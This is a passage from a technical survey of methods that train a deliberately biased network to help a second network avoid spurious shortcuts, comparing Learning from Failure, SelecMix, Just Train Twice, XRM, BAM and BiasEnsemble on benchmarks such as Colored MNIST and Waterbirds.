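| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

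The method beats group DRO in every row without using group labels, but it is still far from removing the effect of the bias. Training on uncorrelated data gave 96.41% accuracy on Colored MNIST and 80.00% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With 99% aligned examples, the method recovers about half of the lost accuracy on Colored MNIST and a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

With 99% of training examples aligned, Learning from Failure also lowers accuracy on aligned test images, from almost 100% with ordinary training to about 72%. These two figures are calculated from the unbiased accuracy and the accuracy on conflicting images, since one tenth of the unbiased Colored MNIST test set is aligned. Accuracy on conflicting images rose from 44.83% to 74.19%. The robust network no longer benefits from the color, and the weights leave it little to learn from except the 600 conflicting images among the 60,000 training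 images.

The results on photographs are more mixed. In CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, unbiased accuracy rose from 70.25% to 84.24% for hair color, just below group DRO's 85.43%, but only from 62.00% to 66.20% for heavy makeup. Average accuracy on BAR rose from 51.85% to 62.98%, so the weights can help even without clear exceptions in the training set. However, accuracy with ordinary training had a standard deviation of almost six points across three runs.

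In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) later found that Learning from Failure lowered accuracy on biased subsets of UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by age, gender and race. They tested four combinations of task and shortcut. Ordinary training reached between 74% and 92% unbiased accuracy, and Learning from Failure was 6 to 11 points worse in all four. This is likely because the ordinary networks already used the core feature fairly well, so emphasizing the exceptions helped less, while the low weight on all other examples did more harm.

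### Does the gain come from GCE?

Nam and colleagues tested this by replacing GCE with cross-entropy in the biased network and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives unbiased accuracy when 99% of the training examples are aligned. The two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 use different types of corruption.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Biased network trained with cross-entropy | Biased network trained with GCE |
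|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

When cross-entropy replaces GCE, almost all of the benefit disappears, and on Colored MNIST the second network and the weighting scheme together bring no improvement. The learning curves show that the network trained with cross-entropy classified about half of the conflicting images correctly. It had therefore already learned part of the task, and its losses no longer separated conflicting images from aligned ones. The network trained with GCE classified all the aligned images correctly but did little better than chance on the conflicting ones.

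The weighting rule also affects accuracy. Nam and colleagues kept the GCE-trained network but replaced their weighting rule with the one from RUBi, an earlier method that uses the biased network's output to mask the robust network's predictions. With this change, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.41%.

This experiment does not prove that a biased network needs GCE. The cross-entropy version trained alongside the robust network for all 100 epochs on Colored MNIST, whereas Just Train Twice stops its ordinary network early to keep it biased. Hwang and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with Learning from Failure on their own versions of the datasets with 1% exceptions, trying six stopping points between 1 and 50 epochs for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice reached 62.35% on Colored MNIST and 28.55% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, against 78.64% and 33.50% for Learning from Failure. The method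 with GCE therefore did better even when the other's stopping point was tuned, but the two also differ in how they use the biased network, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

### Choosing q

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7 in all their experiments because Zhang and Sabuncu had done so, who chose it for noisy labels as a compromise between fast training and resistance to wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu found that, above a certain q, the network did not memorize the wrong labels before training converged, and that noisier data required a larger q. At 0.7, they saw no memorization with up to half of the labels wrong. In shortcut benchmarks, the exceptions usually make up 5% of the data or less, and the aim is a network that fails on them rather than one that is accurate overall, so there is no particular reason to expect the same value to be best.

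The formulas show the trade-off in choosing q. The second column below gives the conflicting examples' share of the total pull in the earlier case, which had 990 aligned examples at p = 0.9 and 10 conflicting ones at p = 0.1. The last two columns give the pull on an example before training, assuming that an untrained network gives every class equal probability.

| q | Conflicting share | Pull peaks at p = | First pull, 10 classes | First pull, 1,000 classes |
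|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 8.3% | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.9% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

A larger q further reduces the influence of the exceptions, but it also reduces the influence of every example that the network cannot yet classify. At the start of training, these include the aligned examples from which the network should learn the shortcut. The problem grows with the number of classes. Ou and Zhang trained networks on correctly labeled data. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 92.96% with cross-entropy and 91.93% with mean absolute error. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it was 71.02% and 9.85%. GCE, tuned for CIFAR-100, reached 70.14%.

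Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, attribute this failure to the small initial gradients and describe two remedies. The first is to calculate settings such as q from the number of classes, without training any networks. As a rough example, q of about 0.23 gives a task with 1,000 classes the same initial factor p^q as q = 0.7 gives a task with ten. The second remedy is to add a constant to the correct class's logit during training, which raises p on every example and restores the gradients. The usual shortcut benchmarks have two to ten classes, so this problem hardly arises there, but a network trained with q = 0.7 on a dataset with hundreds of classes could learn neither the shortcut nor the task.

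*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) traces the same underfitting to GCE with softmax not being convex in the logits. It derives a convex version that trains faster and gives better calibrated probabilities, especially with noisy labels. This version would probably be a poor loss for training a biased network, because the pull needs to fade on the examples that the network gets most confidently wrong. A convex loss's pull on the correct class's logit cannot weaken as that logit falls, so those examples would again pull hardest.

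Few studies have directly tested q for shortcuts. *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (2022) uses the loss and weight from Learning from Failure in a larger method for graph data, and tests q at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy was fairly stable, though with one network type it was lower at 0.1, where GCE is nearly the same as cross-entropy. Other parts of the larger method may compensate for a badly chosen q, so accuracy may not be as stable with Learning from Failure alone.

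In language tasks, the best setting seems to vary more. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, train a small auxiliary model and then a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. They observed that these classifiers learn shortcuts faster than a classifier that chooses among all the classes, and become confident on the exceptions later. If c is the auxiliary model's probability for an example's correct label, the classifier for a class gives its own examples the weight c^α and examples of other classes the weight (1 − c)^α. The first weight has the same form as the GCE factor, but uses the auxiliary model's probability. The second gives more weight to exceptions from other classes, so that each classifier learns only the shortcut of its own class.

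Jeon and colleagues set α to 0.2 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.3 for recognizing paraphrases and 0.01 for checking facts. At 0.01, an example with a probability of 0.1 keeps 98% of its weight, so there is almost no amplification. The complete method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 72.6% but lowered it on the ordinary MultiNLI test from 84.5% to 82.7%.

### Biasing the representation instead of the output

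GCE acts on a network's predictions. It encourages the network to separate classes by the shortcut, but it doesn't require the network to represent two red digits similarly if they have different labels. Hwang and colleagues wanted a biased network that could measure how similar two examples are in their shortcut features, so they applied the same idea to a contrastive loss, which trains a network to place similar examples close together.

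The network turns each example i in a batch into a list of numbers zᵢ, called an embedding, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two examples is the product zᵢ · zₖ. For each pair, the loss uses the probability

pᵢₖ = exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant that Hwang and colleagues set to 0.2. The existing supervised contrastive loss averages −log pᵢₖ over all the examples k that have the same label as i, and so draws examples with the same label together. The generalized supervised contrastive loss multiplies each of these terms by pᵢₖ^q, again with q = 0.7. Training treats this factor as a fixed weight and does not try to change it.

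Suppose a red 0 has a similarity of 0.9 to another red 0 and 0.1 to a blue 0. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e^(0.8/0.2), or about 55, and the weights by a factor of 55^0.7, or about 16. The weighted loss therefore pushes the network most strongly to draw the two red images together. Hwang and colleagues saw examples group by shortcut at first and then gradually regroup by label under the unweighted loss, but stay grouped by shortcut throughout training under the weighted loss.

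SelecMix uses these embeddings to create new exceptions for the robust network. For each example in a batch, it selects a partner in one of two ways:

- the least similar example with the same label, such as a blue 0 for a red 0;
- the most similar example with a different label, such as a red 7 for a red 0.

Either partner is likely to be an exception, since most examples are aligned. The method blends the two images, with the partner making up at least half of the mixture, and gives the result the partner's label. The robust network trains on many variations of the few exceptions, whereas Learning from Failure only increases the weight of the originals.

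On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, the method reached 38.14% unbiased accuracy, compared with 29.36% for Learning from Failure and 23.26% for ordinary training. On the bias-conflicting faces of BFFHQ, the accuracies were 71.60%, 65.60% and 56.20%, in the same order. The method also did slightly better than ordinary training on all four UTKFace combinations, where Learning from Failure had done worse, and it was more robust to incorrect training labels.

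Two further tests examine the biased representation separately from the blending. In one, Hwang and colleagues measured how well each biased network could predict the shortcut feature on Corrupted CIFAR-10. For their own network, they added a linear classifier and trained it with shortcut labels.

| Exceptions in the training data | GCE, as in Learning from Failure | Contrastive network |
|---|---|---|
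| 0.5% | 77.44% | 95.45% |
| 1% | 73.01% | 93.39% |
| 2% | 67.00% | 92.89% |
| 5% | 55.58% | 87.28% |

The GCE-trained network becomes much less biased as exceptions become more common. This is consistent with *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), which found that GCE does not make the biased network fully biased. The comparison somewhat favors the contrastive network, because only that network received shortcut labels for its final layer.

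The other test avoids this problem. Hwang and colleagues combined SelecMix with Learning from Failure on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, and changed only how SelecMix selected partners. Accuracy was 43.68% with the contrastive embeddings and 38.05% with the same similarity measure applied to a GCE-trained network's embeddings. It was 43.35% with the true shortcut labels, so the biased representation was as useful as knowing the shortcut. Most of the contrastive embeddings' advantage over GCE came from finding examples with different labels but similar shortcut features, the comparison that a loss on the output supports least.

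All these figures are based on the best test accuracy that Hwang and colleagues observed during training, so they are higher than a user without a suitable validation set could expect. Hwang and colleagues also warn that their datasets are built to make the shortcut easy to learn, and that the method could make a network less robust on data where the shortcut is not easy to learn.

More recent methods also look for shortcuts in a network's representation, but rely less on training a second network. *Let Samples Speak* leaves the trained encoder unchanged and adds a single linear transformation after it to remove the shortcut features. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that any one representation gives incomplete and possibly noisy evidence, since a shortcut that is obscure in one may be clear in another. Their method groups the examples of each class in several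 representation spaces and combines the results.

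## Keeping the network from memorizing the exceptions

GCE keeps a network biased by changing the loss. Just Train Twice and BAM (bias amplification) instead train the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy on all the data. Just Train Twice stops training before the network has fitted the exceptions, and BAM adds another way to lower the loss on the exceptions.

### What memorization does

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found that whether a network learns the core feature or memorizes the exceptions can depend on whether the inputs contain details unique to single examples. Their artificial inputs had a core feature, a shortcut made easier to learn by scaling it up, and many random numbers unrelated to the label. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. Without the random numbers, the network learned the shortcut first,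 then used the core feature to fit the remaining examples, and it classified new exceptions correctly. When the random numbers were included, the network used them to memorize the exceptions. Once the training loss reached zero, the network stopped learning the core feature any further, and it failed on new exceptions.

The two-weight network from the section on learning order can reproduce this. Its core feature has size 1 and its shortcut has size 3 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. After enough training, that network relied on the core feature alone. Now take 20 training examples, one of them an exception, and give each example an extra input of its own, which has size √20 (about 4.5) in that example and is zero in all others. Starting from zero, gradient descent on squared error finds the smallest weights that fit every label, measured by the sum of their squares. The weights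 on the shortcut and the core feature both come to 0.21. For examples with the label 1, the output is made up as follows:

| | From the shortcut and core feature | From the example's own input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training example | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Conflicting training example | −0.42 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| New aligned example | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| New conflicting example | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |

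The network classifies all 20 training examples correctly but misclassifies every new exception. It is still biased, even though its error set is empty. Bayat and colleagues similarly proved that a linear classifier that fits all its training data predicts the label that the shortcut indicates on almost every new example, if the irrelevant details are numerous enough and the shortcut is strong enough.

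Real networks show signs of the same behavior. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the probability a network gave to a photograph's correct label would fall if that photograph were left out of training. The drop was generally larger for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, so the network's success on the exceptions depended more on having seen those particular photographs.

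*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared training and test accuracy in each group. The paper's ordinary network, a ResNet-50, correctly classified 69.6% of the training photographs of waterbirds on land, but only 57.0% of the test photographs. For landbirds on water, the figures were 47.8% and 35.7%. In the two aligned groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, training and test accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

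You and colleagues then zeroed out as many as three of the network's channels, those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points in the conflicting groups but by no more than 2.2 points in the aligned ones, while test accuracy on the conflicting groups stayed fairly stable. A small part of the network therefore seems to store much of what the network has memorized. *FairDropout* (2025) builds on a technique for locating memorization inside a network, which its inventors had used on mislabeled examples, and applies it to shortcuts.

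### Just Train Twice

Stopping early can work because the network learns the shortcut before it fits the exceptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, when the shortcut is strong and reliable enough to dominate early in training, there is an initial period in which aligned examples have a loss below log 2 and conflicting examples have a loss above it. In a task with two classes, a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. An error set collected during this period would therefore contain exactly the exceptions if the network behaved like the average in the theorem. That average is over the random starting weights of very wide networks, and the theorem does not give the length of the period for a given dataset.

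The method of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a network with ordinary cross-entropy for T epochs.
2. Collect its error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set many times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way.

If the upsampling factor in step 3 is 1, the method is ordinary training. Both networks have the same architecture and mostly the same settings, and both start from pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues tried T = 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds, and 1 and 2 on the other datasets, which are much larger and so give the network many more updates per epoch. The best settings were 60 epochs and a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 on both text datasets. On the two image datasets, they used a very low learning rate and a strong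 penalty on large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting individual images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, uses a group label for every training example, so it is a rough upper limit on the other methods' accuracy. The last column is the share of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO that Just Train Twice closes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Gap closed |
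|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CivilComments, about 4 on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and 7.6 on CelebA. Liu and colleagues point out that just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the result there is less impressive than it looks.

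Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice beat Learning from Failure on all four of their datasets, whereas Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The conditions were quite different, so neither ranking reliably shows which method will do better on a new dataset. Liu and colleagues used pretrained networks on tasks with two or three classes, and tuned both methods with group labels. On CivilComments, the best value of q for Learning from Failure was 0.00001, which makes GCE nearly identical to cross-entropy.

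### What the error set contained

The 49 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds error set made up 19.1% of it, so the whole set had about 257 examples. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, so the other counts can be estimated. The last column shows the makeup of the new training set after upsampling by an illustrative factor of 50.

| Group | Training examples | In the error set | Share of group found | Share of data before | Share of data after |
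|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 12.9% | 22.0% | 44.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37.0% | 3.8% | 20.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 14.1% |

At a factor of 50, waterbirds on land make up 49 × 50 + 7 = 2,457 of the 257 × 50 + 4,538 = 17,388 examples, or 14.1%. At the factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues used, the share is 16.2%. No factor can raise it above 19.1%, the group's share of the error set.

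The high recall on the smallest group hides a weaker result overall. The set contains only 117 of the 240 exceptions, because the network classified most of the landbirds on water correctly. Exceptions make up 46% of the set, well below what a network faithful to the shortcut would give. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the expected share:

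share of exceptions = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of aligned examples in the training data, and ε is how often the network's prediction departs from the shortcut. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the result is 0.049 / 0.068, or 72%. So even if a network follows the shortcut 98% of the time, more than a quarter of the examples it gets wrong are aligned, because aligned examples are so much more common.

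The formula assumes that departures from the background rule are equally common among aligned and conflicting examples. On the counts above, Liu and colleagues' network departed from the rule on about 263 photographs, and in 252 of these it called a bird on water a landbird. It had learned to use the background and also to favor the more common class.

Upsampling this imperfect set still removes most of the background's value as a predictor. In the original data, a network that uses only the background is right on 95% of the photographs. After upsampling by a factor of 50, it would be right on 66%, compared with 59% for a network that called every bird a waterbird. The new network therefore has to learn more about the birds to reach a low loss.

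An error set with a higher share of true exceptions would not necessarily work better. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the group labels to upsample only the true exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, only slightly better than with ordinary training. They attribute this to the imbalance between the two labels.

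A further reason may be that the aligned waterbirds in the error set happen to keep the background from predicting the label in the opposite direction. If only the exceptions were upsampled, the 184 landbirds on water would each appear 50 times and the 1,057 waterbirds on water once, so 90% of the birds on water would be landbirds. Someone who knew every group could avoid this by weighting each group separately, and Liu and colleagues note that this works much better than upsampling all the exceptions by the same factor.

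In another test, they replaced each example in the error set with a random example from the same group, and worst-group accuracy was almost unchanged at 86.0%. It dropped substantially when they replaced the set's aligned examples with random aligned ones regardless of group, most of which would be landbirds on land. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from how many examples of each group the set contained, rather than which photographs they were.

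Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Liu and colleagues tried recomputing it from the robust network's own mistakes during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs, 72.1% with every 20, 86.8% with every 30, and 88.6% with every 50. Frequent updates probably lower accuracy because the exceptions leave the set as soon as the network fits them, lose their extra weight, and then become mistakes again. A separate biased network avoids this cycle because its mistakes do not change while the robust network learns.

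### Choosing when to stop

Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and fell on either side. A network stopped too soon makes many mistakes unrelated to the shortcut, and one stopped too late has fitted many of the exceptions. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without early stopping.

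Accuracy on a validation set, the usual signal for early stopping, may peak only after a network has memorized the exceptions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports experiments on photographs of cats and dogs, mixed with photographs of automobiles that carried random labels. A network can fit the automobiles only by memorizing them. The larger, deeper image networks reached their best accuracy on new photographs of cats and dogs after they had memorized every automobile. Someone who waited for average accuracy to peak would probably collect the error set too late. Liu and colleagues instead chose T with their group-labeled validation set.

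Pezeshki and colleagues avoid this problem with cross-risk minimization (XRM), which trains two networks, each on a different random half of the data, and treats an example as an exception if either network misclassifies it. Even if one network memorizes an exception, the other has not trained on it and can still misclassify it.

This is not enough by itself, because an ordinary network also classifies many new exceptions correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, therefore makes both networks more biased during training. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM is likely to replace the example's label with that wrong prediction, and the other network then trains on it. With groups inferred by XRM, group DRO reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, averaged over ten runs. With human group labels, it reached 86.5% and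 88.3%. XRM needs no stopping point or group labels, but it is more complicated than training one biased network on all the data with its original labels.

It may be possible to find the exceptions even after the network has memorized them. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) fully trained a network on Waterbirds, then blurred every training photograph and recorded which predictions changed. A rule shared by thousands of photographs should survive blurring better than a fit to the details of one photograph. Predictions changed for about 70% of the photographs in each conflicting group, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The procedure flagged 462 photographs, including 169 exceptions. This was 70% of all exceptions, compared with 49% in the error set of Just Train Twice, but the procedure also produced more false alarms.

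Kumar used the flags to balance the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The evidence comes from one dataset, one random seed and one size of blur. Blurring also removes fine details of the bird while leaving the colors of the background, so the predictions that changed may include some that the network had based on the bird itself. The flags would then still be useful, but for a different reason from the one Kumar gives.

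### A variable that absorbs the hard labels

Like GCE, BAM comes from research on noisy labels. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) added a trainable variable for each training example to the network's output, and proved that a network trained this way can still generalize to correctly labeled data. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) use the same variable to make a network more biased.

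The biased network minimizes

R(θ, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the list of logits that the network gives example i, and bᵢ is a list of the same length that belongs to this example alone. B is the collection of all these lists. They start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the network's parameters θ. The constant λ sets their strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy.

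Suppose the network has learned to classify birds on water as waterbirds, and gives a landbird on water logits of 2 for waterbird and −2 for landbird. As before, the pull on the correct class's logit is 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the correct class after adding the variable.

| Network's logits (waterbird, landbird) | Added by the variable | Sum | p for landbird | Pull on the network |
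|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, −2 | −4, 4 | −2, 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

By the last row, the variable has fitted the label and the gradient reaching the network is almost zero, although the network's own logits are still wrong. In practice the network's logits would also move meanwhile, so the outcome depends on which of the two fits the label first. An aligned example depends much less on its variable, because the network learns it quickly and leaves only a small loss. After this stage, Li and colleagues discard the variables and collect the examples that the network alone misclassifies. These now include the landbird on water, even though its training loss was close to zero.

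In plain gradient descent, the contribution of bᵢ to the logits grows in proportion to the square of the strength λ. The gradient with respect to bᵢ is λ times the gradient with respect to the logits, and the change in bᵢ is multiplied by λ again when it is added to them. One step therefore changes the contribution 10,000 times as much at λ = 50 as at λ = 0.5. If λ were large enough, the variables could fit every label before the network learned anything, including the shortcut. Li and colleagues say that this does not happen with a suitable λ.

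After 20 epochs on Waterbirds, the variables for the exceptions were generally larger and favored the correct class, while those for the aligned examples stayed closer to zero. On versions of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST with controlled group sizes, the variables for the two kinds of example moved further apart as training continued, whereas under ordinary training, more epochs make the exceptions harder to tell from other examples.

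### Continuing with the same network

In its second stage, BAM upsamples the error set as Just Train Twice does, but it keeps training the biased network instead of starting a new one. Li and colleagues compared the two options on Waterbirds with λ = 50, using 11 values of T between 10 and 120 epochs, three upsampling factors and three random seeds. Continuing with the biased network gave higher worst-group accuracy at every T. Both options used the same error set for each T, so the difference cannot come from identifying the exceptions better.

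This is a little surprising, since the continued network starts out relying heavily on the background. Li and colleagues suggest that the biased knowledge from the first stage helps the network become robust later, but the comparison does not test that explanation. The result does mean that part of BAM's advantage over Just Train Twice may not come from the variables.

The tests of λ also suggest that a strong variable is unnecessary when the other settings are well chosen. For values between 0.5 and 100, the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 88.5% to 89.5% with no clear trend, even though the variables grow much more slowly at 0.5 than at 50.

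Its main benefit is probably that it makes the stopping point less important. With λ = 70, worst-group accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% whether the first stage lasted 80, 100 or 120 epochs. With λ = 50, it fell slightly, from 88.1% at 80 epochs to 86.9% at 120. Just Train Twice deteriorated well before that point. These long runs used only Waterbirds. For their main results, Li and colleagues still stopped the first stage early, after 20 epochs on Waterbirds and after one or two on the other datasets.

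They also reran Just Train Twice with its published code. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three random seeds for the rerun and BAM. Correct-n-Contrast infers groups from the output of an ordinary network and trains the robust network with a contrastive loss. The Correct-n-Contrast figures come from its own paper, which does not cover MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Just Train Twice, original | Just Train Twice, rerun | BAM | Correct-n-Contrast |
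|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 86.8 ± 1.6% | 89.2 ± 0.3% | 88.5 ± 0.3% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 78.7 ± 1.2% | 83.5 ± 0.9% | 88.8 ± 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 68.1 ± 0.9% | 71.2 ± 1.6% | – |
| CivilComments | 69.3% | 77.7 ± 1.7% | 79.3 ± 2.7% | 68.9 ± 2.1% |

BAM did better than the rerun of Just Train Twice on every dataset, by 1.6 to 4.8 points. On CivilComments, the difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation. On MultiNLI, BAM beat the rerun but not the original Just Train Twice result, so the comparison depends on which run one trusts. On CelebA, the gain of 4.8 points in the worst group came with a loss of 3.3 points in average accuracy.

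The two results for Just Train Twice on CivilComments differ by more than 8 points, far more than the improvement from BAM. Li and colleagues describe the groups in this dataset by whether a comment mentions any demographic identity, while Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups. This may account for much of the difference. If so, the figures for Correct-n-Contrast may not be comparable with BAM's on this dataset either. Li and colleagues tuned all the BAM results in the table using group labels on a validation set, though they also propose a stopping rule, based on the difference in accuracy between classes, that doesn't need these labels.

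On CelebA, Correct-n-Contrast scored more than 5 points higher than BAM. Li and colleagues attribute this to Correct-n-Contrast's more elaborate training of the robust network, since BAM only upsamples the error set. They suggest that the two methods might work better together, but they did not test the combination. Preventing memorization improves the information that the biased network provides, but on CelebA, using that information better appears to have helped at least as much.

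## Choosing or generating training examples that fit the shortcut

GCE, early stopping and BAM's extra variables leave the exceptions in the biased network's training data and limit what it learns from them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) argue for removing most of the exceptions instead. The network then cannot memorize the removed examples, and the few exceptions that remain provide less training signal for the core feature.

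### What a few exceptions do to the biased network

Lee and colleagues ran two versions of Learning from Failure on data where 1% of the examples were exceptions to the shortcut. In the first, the biased network trained with GCE as usual. In the second, it trained with the true shortcut labels, which should make it as biased as possible. On both Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, the GCE-trained network had higher unbiased accuracy, so it had learned part of the actual task. This made the relative-difficulty weights less useful, which made the robust network less accurate.

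The problem is clearest on photographs. By the end of training, the GCE-trained network correctly classified 55.84% of the bias-conflicting test faces in BFFHQ. A network that used only gender would get none right. On Colored MNIST, its unbiased accuracy was only 15.02%, fairly close to the 10% that color alone would give. But on Colored MNIST test images with the same bias as the training data, its accuracy averaged 88.38%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs, so some of the networks had not fully learned the shortcut.

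Lee and colleagues measured the harm directly by using group labels to remove examples from the biased network's training set, while the robust network still trained on all of them. In this test, the biased network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows the robust network's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST and its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images for BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats. Dogs & Cats is a set of photographs in which fur color is the shortcut.

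| Aligned examples kept | Exceptions kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

This version of Colored MNIST has 491 exceptions among 55,000 images. Removing about 390 of them from the biased network's training data raised the robust network's accuracy by 23 points. Also removing 80% of the aligned examples eliminated most of that gain, because the biased network then had too little data to learn the shortcut well.

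The first and last rows have the same proportion of exceptions, but accuracy is 5 to 8 points higher in the last. A likely reason is that a biased network trained on a random fifth of the data cannot memorize the exceptions in the other four fifths. Utama and colleagues had similarly used a small random sample for their language models.

The test also gives a rough measure of GCE's effect. With every exception left in and GCE in place of cross-entropy, accuracy was 76.81% on Colored MNIST, 71.72% on Dogs & Cats and 69.24% on BFFHQ. Cross-entropy reached about the same accuracy when 60%, 40% and 20% of the exceptions were removed, respectively, so GCE was least effective on the faces in BFFHQ.

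### Filtering the data with five networks

Without group labels, someone has to find the exceptions before removing them. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, does this with several briefly trained networks:

1. Train a new network with GCE on all the data for 1,000 iterations, one fiftieth of the full training run.
2. Record every training example whose correct label gets a probability of at least 0.99.
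3. Repeat this with different starting weights until there are five such records.
4. Keep the examples that appear in at least three of the five records.
5. Train the biased network on the kept examples with cross-entropy, and the robust network alongside it on all the data, using the weights from Learning from Failure.

The biased network still processes the removed examples, because the weights depend on its losses, but it never trains on them.

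The method uses five networks because a shortcut such as gender has several visible parts, and each network tends to learn only some of them. Lee and colleagues mapped which areas of a face most influenced each network's prediction. On average, these areas covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows for one network, and 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows for another. A single network might therefore treat a woman without lipstick as an exception.

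The next table shows how much of the data survived the filter when the training set had about 1% exceptions.

| Dataset | Number of exceptions | Exceptions kept, one network | Exceptions kept, five networks | Aligned kept, one network | Aligned kept, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 491 | 4.64% | 1.42% | 84.10% | 99.96% |
| BFFHQ | 192 | 24.47% | 24.37% | 84.51% | 92.22% |
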